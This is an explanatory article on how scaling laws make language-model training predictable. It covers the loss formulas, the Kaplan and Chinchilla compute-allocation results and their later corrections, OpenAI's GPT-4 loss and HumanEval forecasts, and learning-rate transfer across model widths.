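# How deep-learning training is made predictable across model sizes

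## What it means for training to be predictable across scales

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, which engineers train to predict text. Training is predictable across scales when engineers can train a series of much smaller models, measure how well each one predicts, and use the results to estimate how well a far larger model will do before training it. This relies on the empirical finding that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as the amount of computation rises, if the training method stays the same. Researchers call a formula fitted to such a curve a scaling law. Whether the curve is smooth depends a good deal on how the training is done.

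Developers need forecasts because large training runs are expensive. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. At that pace, a developer's next flagship run is usually bigger than anything it has trained before. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. Repeating those runs ten times to compare ten settings would have used the entire budget. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent about 23% and 12% of their R&D computing budgets on final runs, so at all three companies most of the money went to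 experiments and other work.

Time is also limited. The length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI judges that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because chips and algorithms improve so fast that a team starting later would overtake them. A developer that learns after several months that its learning rate was wrong can't simply start over. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that extensive model-specific tuning is "not feasible" for very large runs.

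### What a training run consists of

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30 (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Unless otherwise stated, "loss" means the average of this quantity over text that the developers kept out of training. It is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

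The adjustable numbers are the parameters, and N is their count. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the network processes a token, and in about twice that much arithmetic when the software works out how to change it. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so the compute C of a run, in floating-point operations or FLOPs, is approximately

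C = 6ND.

For a given compute budget C, a run is compute-optimal if it divides C between parameters and tokens in the way that yields the lowest loss. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. By this rule, a run of 10^18 FLOPs trains a model of about 90 million parameters on 1.8 billion tokens, and a run of 10^24 FLOPs trains one of about 90 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion. Because tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

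Training starts from random parameters. At every step, the software computes the loss on a batch of text and the gradient, which is the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. This is gradient descent, and the learning rate sets the length of the move. A rate that is too low wastes compute, while one that is too high makes the steps overshoot, and the loss may rise.

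Plain gradient descent works poorly on language models, and for years the standard replacement has been AdamW. For each parameter w it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and applies the update

w ← w − η [ m / (√v + ε) + λw ].

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives all parameters steps of broadly similar size, whether their gradients are large or small. The term λw is weight decay, which pulls w towards zero at each step with strength λ.

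The learning rate follows a schedule during a run. In the schedule that Lourie and colleagues used, it rises from near zero during a warmup of at most an eighth of the main run, stays constant, and then falls almost to zero over the last fifth of training. Warmup keeps the first steps small while the running averages are still unreliable, and the final decline lets the parameters settle. A larger batch averages out more of the noise in the gradient, but it allows fewer steps for a fixed number of tokens.

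Models also differ in the shape of their networks. Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives, built as a stack of layers. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token as it passes between layers. The models in *Small-Scale Experiments* range from 2 layers of width 64, with about 3.5 million parameters, to 16 layers of width 1,024, with 270 million.

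Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as learning rate, batch size and weight decay. A recipe is the full set of rules that fixes the hyperparameters, architecture, data and schedule at every model size. A scaling ladder is a series of models of increasing size trained with the same recipe.

### The forecasting formula

The usual formula for a forecast, and the one OpenAI fitted to small runs to forecast GPT-4's final loss, is

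L(C) = aC^b + c,

with a and c positive and b negative. The constant c is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, since nobody could always name the next word with certainty, and c is the level which the curve approaches and never goes below. What lies above it, aC^b, is the excess loss. The exponent b sets how fast the excess shrinks, because every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^b. The amplitude a sets the height of the whole curve.

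Taking logarithms gives ln(L − c) = ln a + b ln C, so the excess loss is a straight line with slope b on logarithmic axes. If b is −0.155, ten times the compute leaves 70% of the excess loss, and halving the excess takes about 88 times the compute. Small forecast errors matter partly because returns are this slow. An error of a few per cent in excess loss can correspond to a large amount of compute.

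The three constants are specific to the recipe and data that produced them. As Zhao and Ren (2026) point out in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, an exponent describes one family of models over the range where it was measured, and a new data distribution or training procedure can change both the slope and the floor. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed published scaling laws and warned that the equation, training setup and fitting method can each alter the result, and with it conclusions such as the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Lourie and colleagues got a reasonable law from each of six conventions for counting parameters, and found that tuning mattered far more than the choice of convention.

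### Four conditions for a forecast

The first condition is that hyperparameters sit near their best values at every model size. If they don't, the measured losses reflect both the benefit of size and the damage from bad settings, and the fit can't separate them. Lourie and colleagues tested how much tuning this takes by sampling hyperparameters at random for models of 4 to 34 million parameters and fitting a law to the best results. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible, and with 16 the points were too noisy to fit reliably. With 64, a law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. The law fitted to their full search predicted the loss of models with 268 million parameters with a typical error of about 0.004 bits per character. This is good evidence that the approach works over an eightfold jump in size, but it doesn't show whether the approach works over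 a thousandfold jump.

Small models are harder to tune than large ones. In the same experiments, the share of random configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. The authors explain this with a quantity γ, the number of independent directions in hyperparameter space that affect the loss. Ignoring seed noise, the gap between the best of M random runs and the true optimum shrinks as M^(−2/γ). To get as close to the optimum as 100 runs do at γ = 2, a search needs about 14 runs at γ = 1 and about 858 at γ = 3. In their data, γ fell to 1 as models grew. That is encouraging for the large run, where developers can't search widely and instead carry settings up by a fixed rule such as muP (maximal update parametrisation). But the forecast is built on small models, so a careless sweep over them can make it wrong.

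A forecast also depends on training staying stable. Large runs sometimes have loss spikes, which are sudden rises in training loss that may recover or end in divergence. If every small run trained smoothly, a line fitted to their losses can't predict an instability that appears only above a certain size. A run that diverges never reaches the forecast loss, and one that recovers may have used part of its compute getting back to its earlier loss.

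Hardware and software must compute the same function at every model size. This is difficult because a small model fits on one chip, while a large one is spread over thousands and often uses less precise number formats to save memory and time. Even in their modestly sized experiments, Lourie and colleagues used one chip for models up to 134 million parameters and eight for the largest. They added up gradients over several small portions of text before each update so that the batch size would not depend on the number of chips. The effect of a bug can also depend on model size. If a programming error leaks a trace of the next token into the input, a large model may be able to exploit it when a small one cannot.

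Finally, random variation must be small compared with the trend. A random seed sets the initial parameters and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seeds end at slightly different losses. Zhao and Ren recommend repeating runs with new seeds and leaving some of the ladder's sizes out of the fit to check whether the curve predicts them. A systematic pattern in the prediction errors is a sign that the slope or the floor is changing.

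### How errors in small runs reach the forecast

The following example shows how close to the best settings is close enough. It has four runs at 10^18, 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs and a target of 10^24 FLOPs, a thousand times the compute of the largest run. We assume for now that the irreducible loss is known to be 1.7 nats and that excess loss falls by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute. The losses below are made up, with round numbers for simplicity.

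| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss (nats) | Excess loss (nats) | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.300 | 1.600 | −1.1 |
| 10^19 | 2.820 | 1.120 | −0.2 |
| 10^20 | 2.484 | 0.784 | 0.7 |
| 10^21 | 2.249 | 0.549 | 1.6 |
| 10^24 (forecast) | 1.888 | 0.188 | |

The weights come from ordinary least squares, the standard way of drawing a line through points. A least-squares forecast is a weighted sum of the measurements, and Lourie and colleagues use this fact to trace errors through a scaling law. Write u for log₁₀ C, ū for the average of u over the K small runs, and u* for the target. The weight on run j is

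h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū) / Σ(u_k − ū)².

Here K is 4, ū is 19.5, u* is 24 and the sum in the denominator is 5, so h_j = 0.25 + 0.9(u_j − 19.5), which gives the four weights in the table. The weights add up to 1. Because the data enter as logarithms of excess loss, a small percentage error in one run's excess loss changes the forecast by about that percentage multiplied by the run's weight.

If poor tuning leaves the excess loss of the 10^21 run 1% too high, the forecast comes out 1.6% too high. The same error in the 10^18 run makes the forecast 1.1% too low, because raising the left end of the line makes it fall more steeply. These effects grow with the distance between the target and the data. For a target of 10^22, only one step past the data, the weights on the runs would be −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

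Tuning errors distort the forecast most when they trend with model size. A uniform 1% error at all four sizes shifts the forecast by only 1%. If the excess loss from mistuning instead grows by one percentage point with each tenfold increase in compute, from zero in the smallest of the four runs to 3% in the largest, the runs contribute 0, −0.2, 1.4 and 4.8 points to the forecast error. The forecast is then 6% too high for a well-tuned large run, which with this slope is equivalent to nearly 50% more compute. A large run whose settings kept drifting at the same rate would match the forecast, but its loss would be needlessly high. If mistuning shrinks with size, from 3% to zero, the forecast is 3% too low, and engineers may look for a fault in a healthy run. This second pattern seems more likely for a team that uses the same number of tuning runs at each size, because small models are so sensitive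 to their settings.

Seed noise has no consistent direction, so its errors combine differently. If each of the four runs has an independent error of 1%, the typical forecast error is about 2.1%, which is 1% times the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

The weights also affect how to divide a tuning budget among model sizes. In an example with four sizes, each requiring four times the compute of the one before, and a target one step beyond the largest, Lourie and colleagues find that the best plan puts the most runs at the smallest size and the most compute at the largest. The second-smallest size has a weight of zero and needs only one run. They have derived this plan but not yet carried it out.

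The discussion so far has treated the irreducible loss as known, but in practice analysts must estimate it from the same few runs, and Zhao and Ren note that its uncertainty is linked to that of the slope and amplitude. In the example above, setting c to 1.6 instead of 1.7 and refitting the line changes the forecast from 1.888 to 1.846 nats, while setting it to 1.8 gives 1.936. Either error is about four times the 0.011 nats caused by the drifting hyperparameters. The mistake is also hard to detect from the small runs. With either wrong value, all four points still lie within about 1% of the fitted line, and seed noise or slightly imperfect tuning could easily hide a discrepancy of that size.

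Lourie and colleagues saw the same thing in real training runs. They fitted several laws independently, each to 128 runs at each of four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data but diverged beyond it, because their estimates of irreducible loss varied widely between samples. They argue that these estimates become reliable only once the curve has begun to flatten, and a series of small models usually stops well before that point.

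## Loss laws from 2017 to the GPT-4 forecast of 2023

Before 2017, a few researchers had plotted how error falls as training data grows, usually for a single application, and theorists had derived formulas for how fast it should fall. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, made the first broad comparison across tasks and networks. A LessWrong post, *scaling laws literature review*, dates the modern study of scaling laws from their work. Over the next six years, researchers made a forecast for GPT-4 across a ten-thousandfold gap in compute. They also published a famous law, but much of its slope turned out to come from badly set up small runs.

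### Error and training data

Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained leading networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on random subsets of standard datasets. Each subset was about twice as large as the one before, and the subsets spanned two to three orders of magnitude in size. At each data size, the team searched for the model size with the lowest error, and in most cases they varied batch size and learning rate too. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

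In all four fields, error fell as a power of the number of training examples. Theory had predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, but the measured ones were mostly much closer to zero: −0.066 for models that predict words, −0.094 for models that predict characters, −0.128 for translation, −0.30 for speech and −0.31 for images. Ten times the data removes 68% of the error if the exponent is −0.5, but only 14% if it is −0.066.

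Nobody could explain these values at the time. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues derived the exponents for data-limited training from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable constants and matched the curves of small GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on two datasets.

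The exponent barely changed with the network's design or the optimizer. Two quite different recurrent networks (the type of language model that preceded transformers) gave word-prediction exponents within about 1% of each other. Replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, lowered the whole character-prediction curve by about 5% but left its slope almost unchanged. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could compare architectures on small datasets and expect the ranking to hold on large ones.

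They also used the line as a diagnostic. Once the training data reached 10% of the text corpus for word models and 2% for character models, the losses rose above the trend. The team suspected poor tuning, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. This check is sensible, but retuning only the runs that miss the line won't reveal bad settings in the runs used to fit it.

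### Model size and compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the method to transformers, and to parameters and compute as well as data. Most of them worked at OpenAI. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They found three power laws, each of which holds when the other two quantities aren't the bottleneck:

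L ∝ N^(−0.076), L ∝ D^(−0.095), L ∝ C^(−0.050).

The fits covered six orders of magnitude in parameters, eight in compute and a little over two in data. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. The network's shape hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size.

The most influential result was about how to split a compute budget between parameters and tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of data as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as many tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion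 tokens.

The exponent of 0.73 already included a correction. Kaplan and colleagues had trained most of their models with the same batch size, about 524,000 tokens, which they knew wasted compute on the small ones. The uncorrected data gave an exponent of 0.88. To correct this, they estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a small batch, using a formula for the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches save few training steps.

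"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also pointed out that its own laws must fail at some scale. If data grows only as C^0.27, where C is compute, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The paper estimated that this would happen at about 10^4 petaflop-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten, and called that point "many orders of magnitude away". Gopher came close to it in 2021, with 5.8 × 10^23 FLOPs of training compute.

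### The missing constant

Kaplan's three formulas have no floor, so each implies that loss falls to zero with enough scale. Hestness and colleagues had already described a region of irreducible error at the end of every learning curve, but had reached it only on toy problems. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on images, video, mathematics problems and combinations of text and pictures. For each, they fitted the loss with a power law plus a constant, which is the floor.

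| Data | Irreducible loss (nats per token) | Exponent of excess loss in compute | Exponent of best model size in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 3.13 | −0.19 | 0.64 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 2.21 | −0.10 | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.95 | −0.14 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.14 | −0.17 | 0.69 |
| Language | none fitted | −0.048 | 0.73 |

Henighan and colleagues interpreted the two parts using information theory. The constant estimates the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of the data, and the excess loss estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. They tested the constant by fitting it twice, once against model size and once against compute. For ordinary images the two values agreed to within 0.01 nats. For mathematics they were 0.28 and 0.14, and the team suspected that weight decay had distorted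 the compute fit. For language, even GPT-3 was too small to reveal a constant, so the law remained a pure power law.

Leaving a nonzero constant out of a loss law can cause large forecast errors even when the fit looks good. If L = aC^b + c, the slope of ln L against ln C is b(L − c)/L, which is smaller in magnitude than b and shrinks toward zero as the loss approaches c. Over a limited range of compute, the resulting curve is hard to distinguish from a straight line. The four invented runs in the previous section's table have a floor of 1.7 nats and a true exponent of −0.155. A pure power law fitted to them passes within 1.5% of every point but has an exponent of −0.055. Its forecast at 10^24 FLOPs is 1.51 nats, which is below the floor, while the true value is 1.888.

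Kaplan's fit to the uncorrected data had an exponent of −0.057, which seems to have been so small largely because the fit assumed a floor of zero. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, generated artificial training curves from a later formula with a floor, in which excess loss falls with an exponent of −0.155 to −0.178. They used Kaplan's range of model sizes and method of counting parameters. When they fitted a pure power law to these curves, they got an exponent of −0.066 to −0.069. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a researcher's post on the theory of these laws, also attributes the biased early exponents to the implicit assumption of a zero floor.

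### Chinchilla

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) re-examined how to divide compute between model size and training data. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways.

The first was to train each model size for four different lengths of time and record, at every level of compute, which run had the lowest loss. The best model size grew as C^0.50. For the second, they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs and trained models of many sizes at each. A model that is too small for its budget lacks capacity and one that is too large sees too little text, so the losses at each budget form a valley. The bottoms of the valleys gave an exponent of 0.49. The third method was to fit a formula to all the final losses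 together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for having finitely many parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on finitely many tokens. The best split follows from substituting D = C/6N and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, which gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At the optimum, then, the two penalties stay in a fixed ratio as compute grows. Solving for N gives

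N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)), D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)), L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, for an exponent of 0.46 relating the optimal number of parameters to compute. All three of their methods gave exponents well below Kaplan's 0.73.

For Gopher's compute budget, Kaplan's formula gives an optimal size of roughly 800 billion parameters, while the three new methods give between 40 and 70 billion. To test this difference at full scale, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts, although Kaplan's formula implied that Gopher would do better because its size was much nearer 800 billion parameters. Chinchilla also scored 67.6%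 on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Chinchilla used AdamW where Gopher had used Adam, which improved its loss, so only part of the margin comes from the split between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that test passages are more likely to appear in the training data of a model trained on four times as much text, so they gave more weight to benchmarks such as MMLU. The comparison is strong evidence against an exponent of 0.73 at that scale, but with only two large runs and none at intermediate sizes, it can't separate 0.46 from 0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight bend in the curve of best model size, and suggested that even their own method might overestimate that size.

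### Why the two exponents differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. In all of Kaplan's runs, the learning rate declined over about 130 billion tokens. A loss measured after 10 billion tokens came from a run whose learning rate had hardly started to fall, so it was higher than it would have been in a run planned for that length. This might have biased the result towards training large models on little data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a similar account, tracing the error to extrapolation from the early part of training.

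Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found that it accounts for little of the gap. They first reproduced Kaplan's set-up and recovered an exponent near the uncorrected 0.88, then corrected the suspected faults one by one. They did over 900 training runs on two datasets, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters.

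| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's, reproduced | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warmup also shortened for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Batch size, learning rate and β₂ tuned by model size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The largest change, of 0.13 to 0.17, came from how parameters were counted. The last layer of a language model multiplies the model's final list of numbers by a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues had left out this layer, along with the table that converts input tokens into numbers, because models of different depths then fell on one curve. The omission has little effect on the count for a large model. With Kaplan's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and not counting the input table,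 the output layer holds 5% of the parameters in a model with 48 layers of width 1,600, but 94% in a model with 2 layers of width 128. Because C = 6ND, leaving it out shrinks N and C by the same factor, and that factor is much larger for small models. This pulls the fitted exponent towards 1.

Warmup accounted for another 0.10. Kaplan raised the learning rate to its full value over 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. At 20 tokens per parameter, the optimal run for a model with 5 million parameters is 100 million tokens, about one sixteenth of that warmup. At low budgets, small models therefore had to train far longer than they should have to finish warmup. After that, the best number of tokens rose only slowly with compute, so nearly all the extra compute seemed to belong in larger models. Porian and colleagues removed the effect by setting the number of warmup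 tokens equal to the number of parameters.

The last fault was that Kaplan's optimiser settings did not change with model size. With batches of 524,000 tokens, that same 5-million-parameter model gets only about 190 updates in its optimal run. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and learning rate on models of up to 108 million parameters, then fitted rules to extrapolate both settings to larger models. They also had to tune β₂, which determines how far back AdamW averages the squared gradients. The usual value of 0.95 averaged over too few steps for small batches, whose gradients are noisy. Together, these changes lowered the exponent by about another 0.1 after the warmup correction.

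The final set-up used a constant learning rate and still gave an exponent of about 0.5. Matching the decay to each run had moved the exponent by only 0.03. Decay does lower the loss, and by more as compute grows, so it matters for forecasting loss even though it hardly affects the best split.

Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained five very small models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and analysed the same runs twice. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. They regard the counting as the main cause, while Porian and colleagues consider all three faults important. The two accounts differ largely because Pearce and Song set out to explain Kaplan's adjusted figure of 0.73, and Porian and colleagues the raw 0.88. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned optimiser settings but restored the faulty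 counting and the long warmup, they got an exponent of 0.717.

How much each fault contributed is uncertain, because Porian and colleagues made their repairs cumulatively and a different order might have divided the total differently. Li and colleagues object that each law rests on only 16 training runs. This is true of the laws with a fixed schedule, where one run per model size supplies the losses at all twelve compute budgets. Porian's experiments were also much smaller than Hoffmann's. But the main pattern appeared on both datasets, although Porian's team had tuned its settings on only one.

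The quality of the fit did not reveal any of these faults. The share of variance explained by the line, R², was 0.998 and 0.999 for the reproduction of Kaplan's faulty set-up, and 0.998 and 0.997 for the fully repaired one. The confidence interval for the faulty exponent on RefinedWeb ran from 0.82 to 0.85, far from the correct value. A fault whose effect changes steadily with model size produces a straight line on logarithmic axes, just as a real law does, and more runs of the same kind only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong slope.

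Extrapolation was a better test. Porian and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to the lowest loss at each compute budget, and the fit extrapolated well for the tuned runs but badly for the others. They then trained a 901-million-parameter model at 8 × 10^19 FLOPs, about three times the largest budget in the fit, and its loss of 2.943 nats lay on the predicted trend. They suggest that a predictable loss trend is a sign of good hyperparameters.

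Even this test can mislead when errors cancel. Long warmup and poor tuning had each raised the losses of the smallest runs by up to half a nat, while leaving out the output layer understated the compute those runs used. These errors nearly offset each other on a plot of loss against compute, so the curve from Kaplan's set-up almost matched the curve from the corrected one. Someone relying only on that plot would have missed the errors and chosen the wrong model size.

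*How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) supports the same diagnosis with results from particle physics. The study trained transformers to classify sprays of particles from a collider, and found that the best learning rate and batch size shift as the training budget grows. When both were tuned at every budget, model size and data grew almost equally, each roughly as the square root of compute. Losses from runs on too few examples were of little use for predicting how the model would behave at high compute.

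### An error in the Chinchilla fit

Hoffmann's third method had its own fault, an error in fitting the formula. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) showed that its results were inconsistent with those of the other two methods. The fitted formula gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The confidence interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also impossibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

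DeepMind had not released the data, so the Epoch AI team recovered it from a chart. They read the position of each point from the graphics file and converted its colour into a loss, accurate to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and set aside five outliers that had very little training data for their model size. Refitting the same formula to the remaining 240 gave constants quite different from DeepMind's.

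| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent of best model size | 0.454 | 0.513 |

The refitted formula recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the first two methods and with Chinchilla itself. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fit was off because their program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the quantity it was minimising so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. It stopped early on the resampled data too, which explains the narrow interval. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper made the error worse, inflating the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

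The correction leaves Hoffmann's practical advice intact but changes the forecast of loss considerably. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the original constants give 1.92 nats and the new ones 1.97. With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, the original formula gives 1.806 nats, which is below the refitted floor of 1.817. Both versions came from essentially the same runs. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for their floor, and they took their data secondhand from a chart, so their constants are uncertain too.

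*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the equal split holds up under sizeable perturbations, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, describes forecasts of two quantities, one of which was the final loss. To predict it, the company fitted Henighan's power law with a constant term to models "trained using the same methodology" with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began and used no partial results from that run.

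OpenAI tested the prediction on its internal codebase because it was a large, convenient body of text that was not in the training data. It chose to predict loss because loss tends to be less noisy than other measures. OpenAI reports that the fitted law predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy", and a plot shows GPT-4's point on the curve. The report doesn't give the size of the error or the values of the law's three constants.

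The GPT-4 forecast was a demanding test because it spanned four orders of magnitude, and faults in the small runs matter more the further a forecast reaches. The most likely explanation for its success is that OpenAI's small models were close to their best settings, although errors that happened to cancel could also produce a single success.

The second forecast concerned an ability. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found an approximate power law in the average logarithm of the pass rate:

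−E_P[log(pass rate(C))] = αC^(−k).

Here α and k are positive constants, and E_P is the average over a set of problems P. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the left-hand side is 2 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 14%. If the value halves with each tenfold increase in compute, a thousand times the compute lowers it to 0.25 and raises the typical pass rate to 78%. Averaging over many problems is important because performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse with scale.

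The small models for this forecast used at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six difficulty buckets by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. The report shows the result for the third-easiest bucket, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions for the other five buckets were almost as good, with the main exception of the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

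OpenAI doesn't explain the miss. It may have occurred because the formula has no constant term, which implies that failures on easy problems disappear altogether. A few ambiguously worded problems would be enough to prevent that. This is a guess, and OpenAI has not published the results for individual problems that could settle it.

OpenAI restricted the law to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough tries, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and very low pass rates take an enormous number of attempts to measure. The law can therefore predict how quickly a weak ability becomes reliable, but not when a model will first solve a problem that all the smaller ones fail. The forecast quantity also differs from GPT-4's headline score on HumanEval, a pass rate of 67.0%, for which the report gives no prediction.

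OpenAI gave the Hindsight Neglect task as an example of an ability that is hard to predict. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, even when the outcome went the other way. Accuracy fell as OpenAI's earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The report says very little about how OpenAI achieved this. The company withheld the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. Its plots show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders can't tell how large the small runs were. They also can't confirm that OpenAI registered its predictions beforehand, because it published them together with the results. Later teams have published forecasts in advance.

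OpenAI has not described the "infrastructure and optimization methods" that it credits for the predictability. Since it considered extensive tuning of the large model infeasible, it presumably had rules for setting the learning rate and other hyperparameters at each size. The accuracy of the loss forecast also suggests that instability did no lasting damage to the training run and that the software behaved consistently from the smallest model to the largest. The GPT-4 report does not confirm any of these inferences in detail.

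## Learning-rate rules for wider and deeper networks, 2021 to 2026

The best learning rate for a narrow network is usually too high for a wide one. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (Lingle, 2024) measured this effect by training conventional 24-layer transformers at three widths and five learning rates. The final losses, in nats, were as follows.

| Learning rate | Width 128 | Width 512 | Width 2,048 |
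|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.841 | 3.013 | 2.738 |
| 0.004 | 3.757 | 2.967 | 2.902 |
| 0.016 | 3.706 | 2.987 | 7.247 |
| 0.063 | 3.879 | 3.383 | 7.477 |
| 0.25 | 4.030 | 7.403 | 7.314 |

The narrowest model did best at a learning rate of 0.016. At width 2,048, training failed at that rate, and the best result came from 0.001, the lowest rate Lingle tried, so the true optimum may be lower. Using 0.001 at every width would avoid the failures, but the smallest model's loss would be 0.135 nats above its best and the middle model's 0.046 above. Errors like these, which shrink as models grow, make a scaling ladder's forecast of the loss too low.

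Developers can measure the best learning rate at several model sizes and extrapolate, or they can choose a parametrisation under which the best rate barely changes with model size. The best-known such parametrisation is muP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived for plain gradient descent in 2021. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, list several signs that frontier developers use something like it. The GPT-4 report cites a muP paper that OpenAI staff co-wrote, Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used muP.

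### Why wide layers need smaller steps

Take a hidden layer that multiplies a list x of n numbers by an n × n matrix W. Each of its outputs is

y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j.

Suppose the entries of x are about 1 in size. Standard parametrisation, the default in common software, draws the initial weights at random with variance 1/n. Each output is then a sum of n independent terms with variance 1/n, so it is also about 1 in size, whatever the width.

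Training changes this. For a single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to W_ij is g_i x_j, where g_i is the gradient with respect to y_i. Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size, which on the first step leaves only the sign:

ΔW_ij ≈ −η sign(g_i) sign(x_j).

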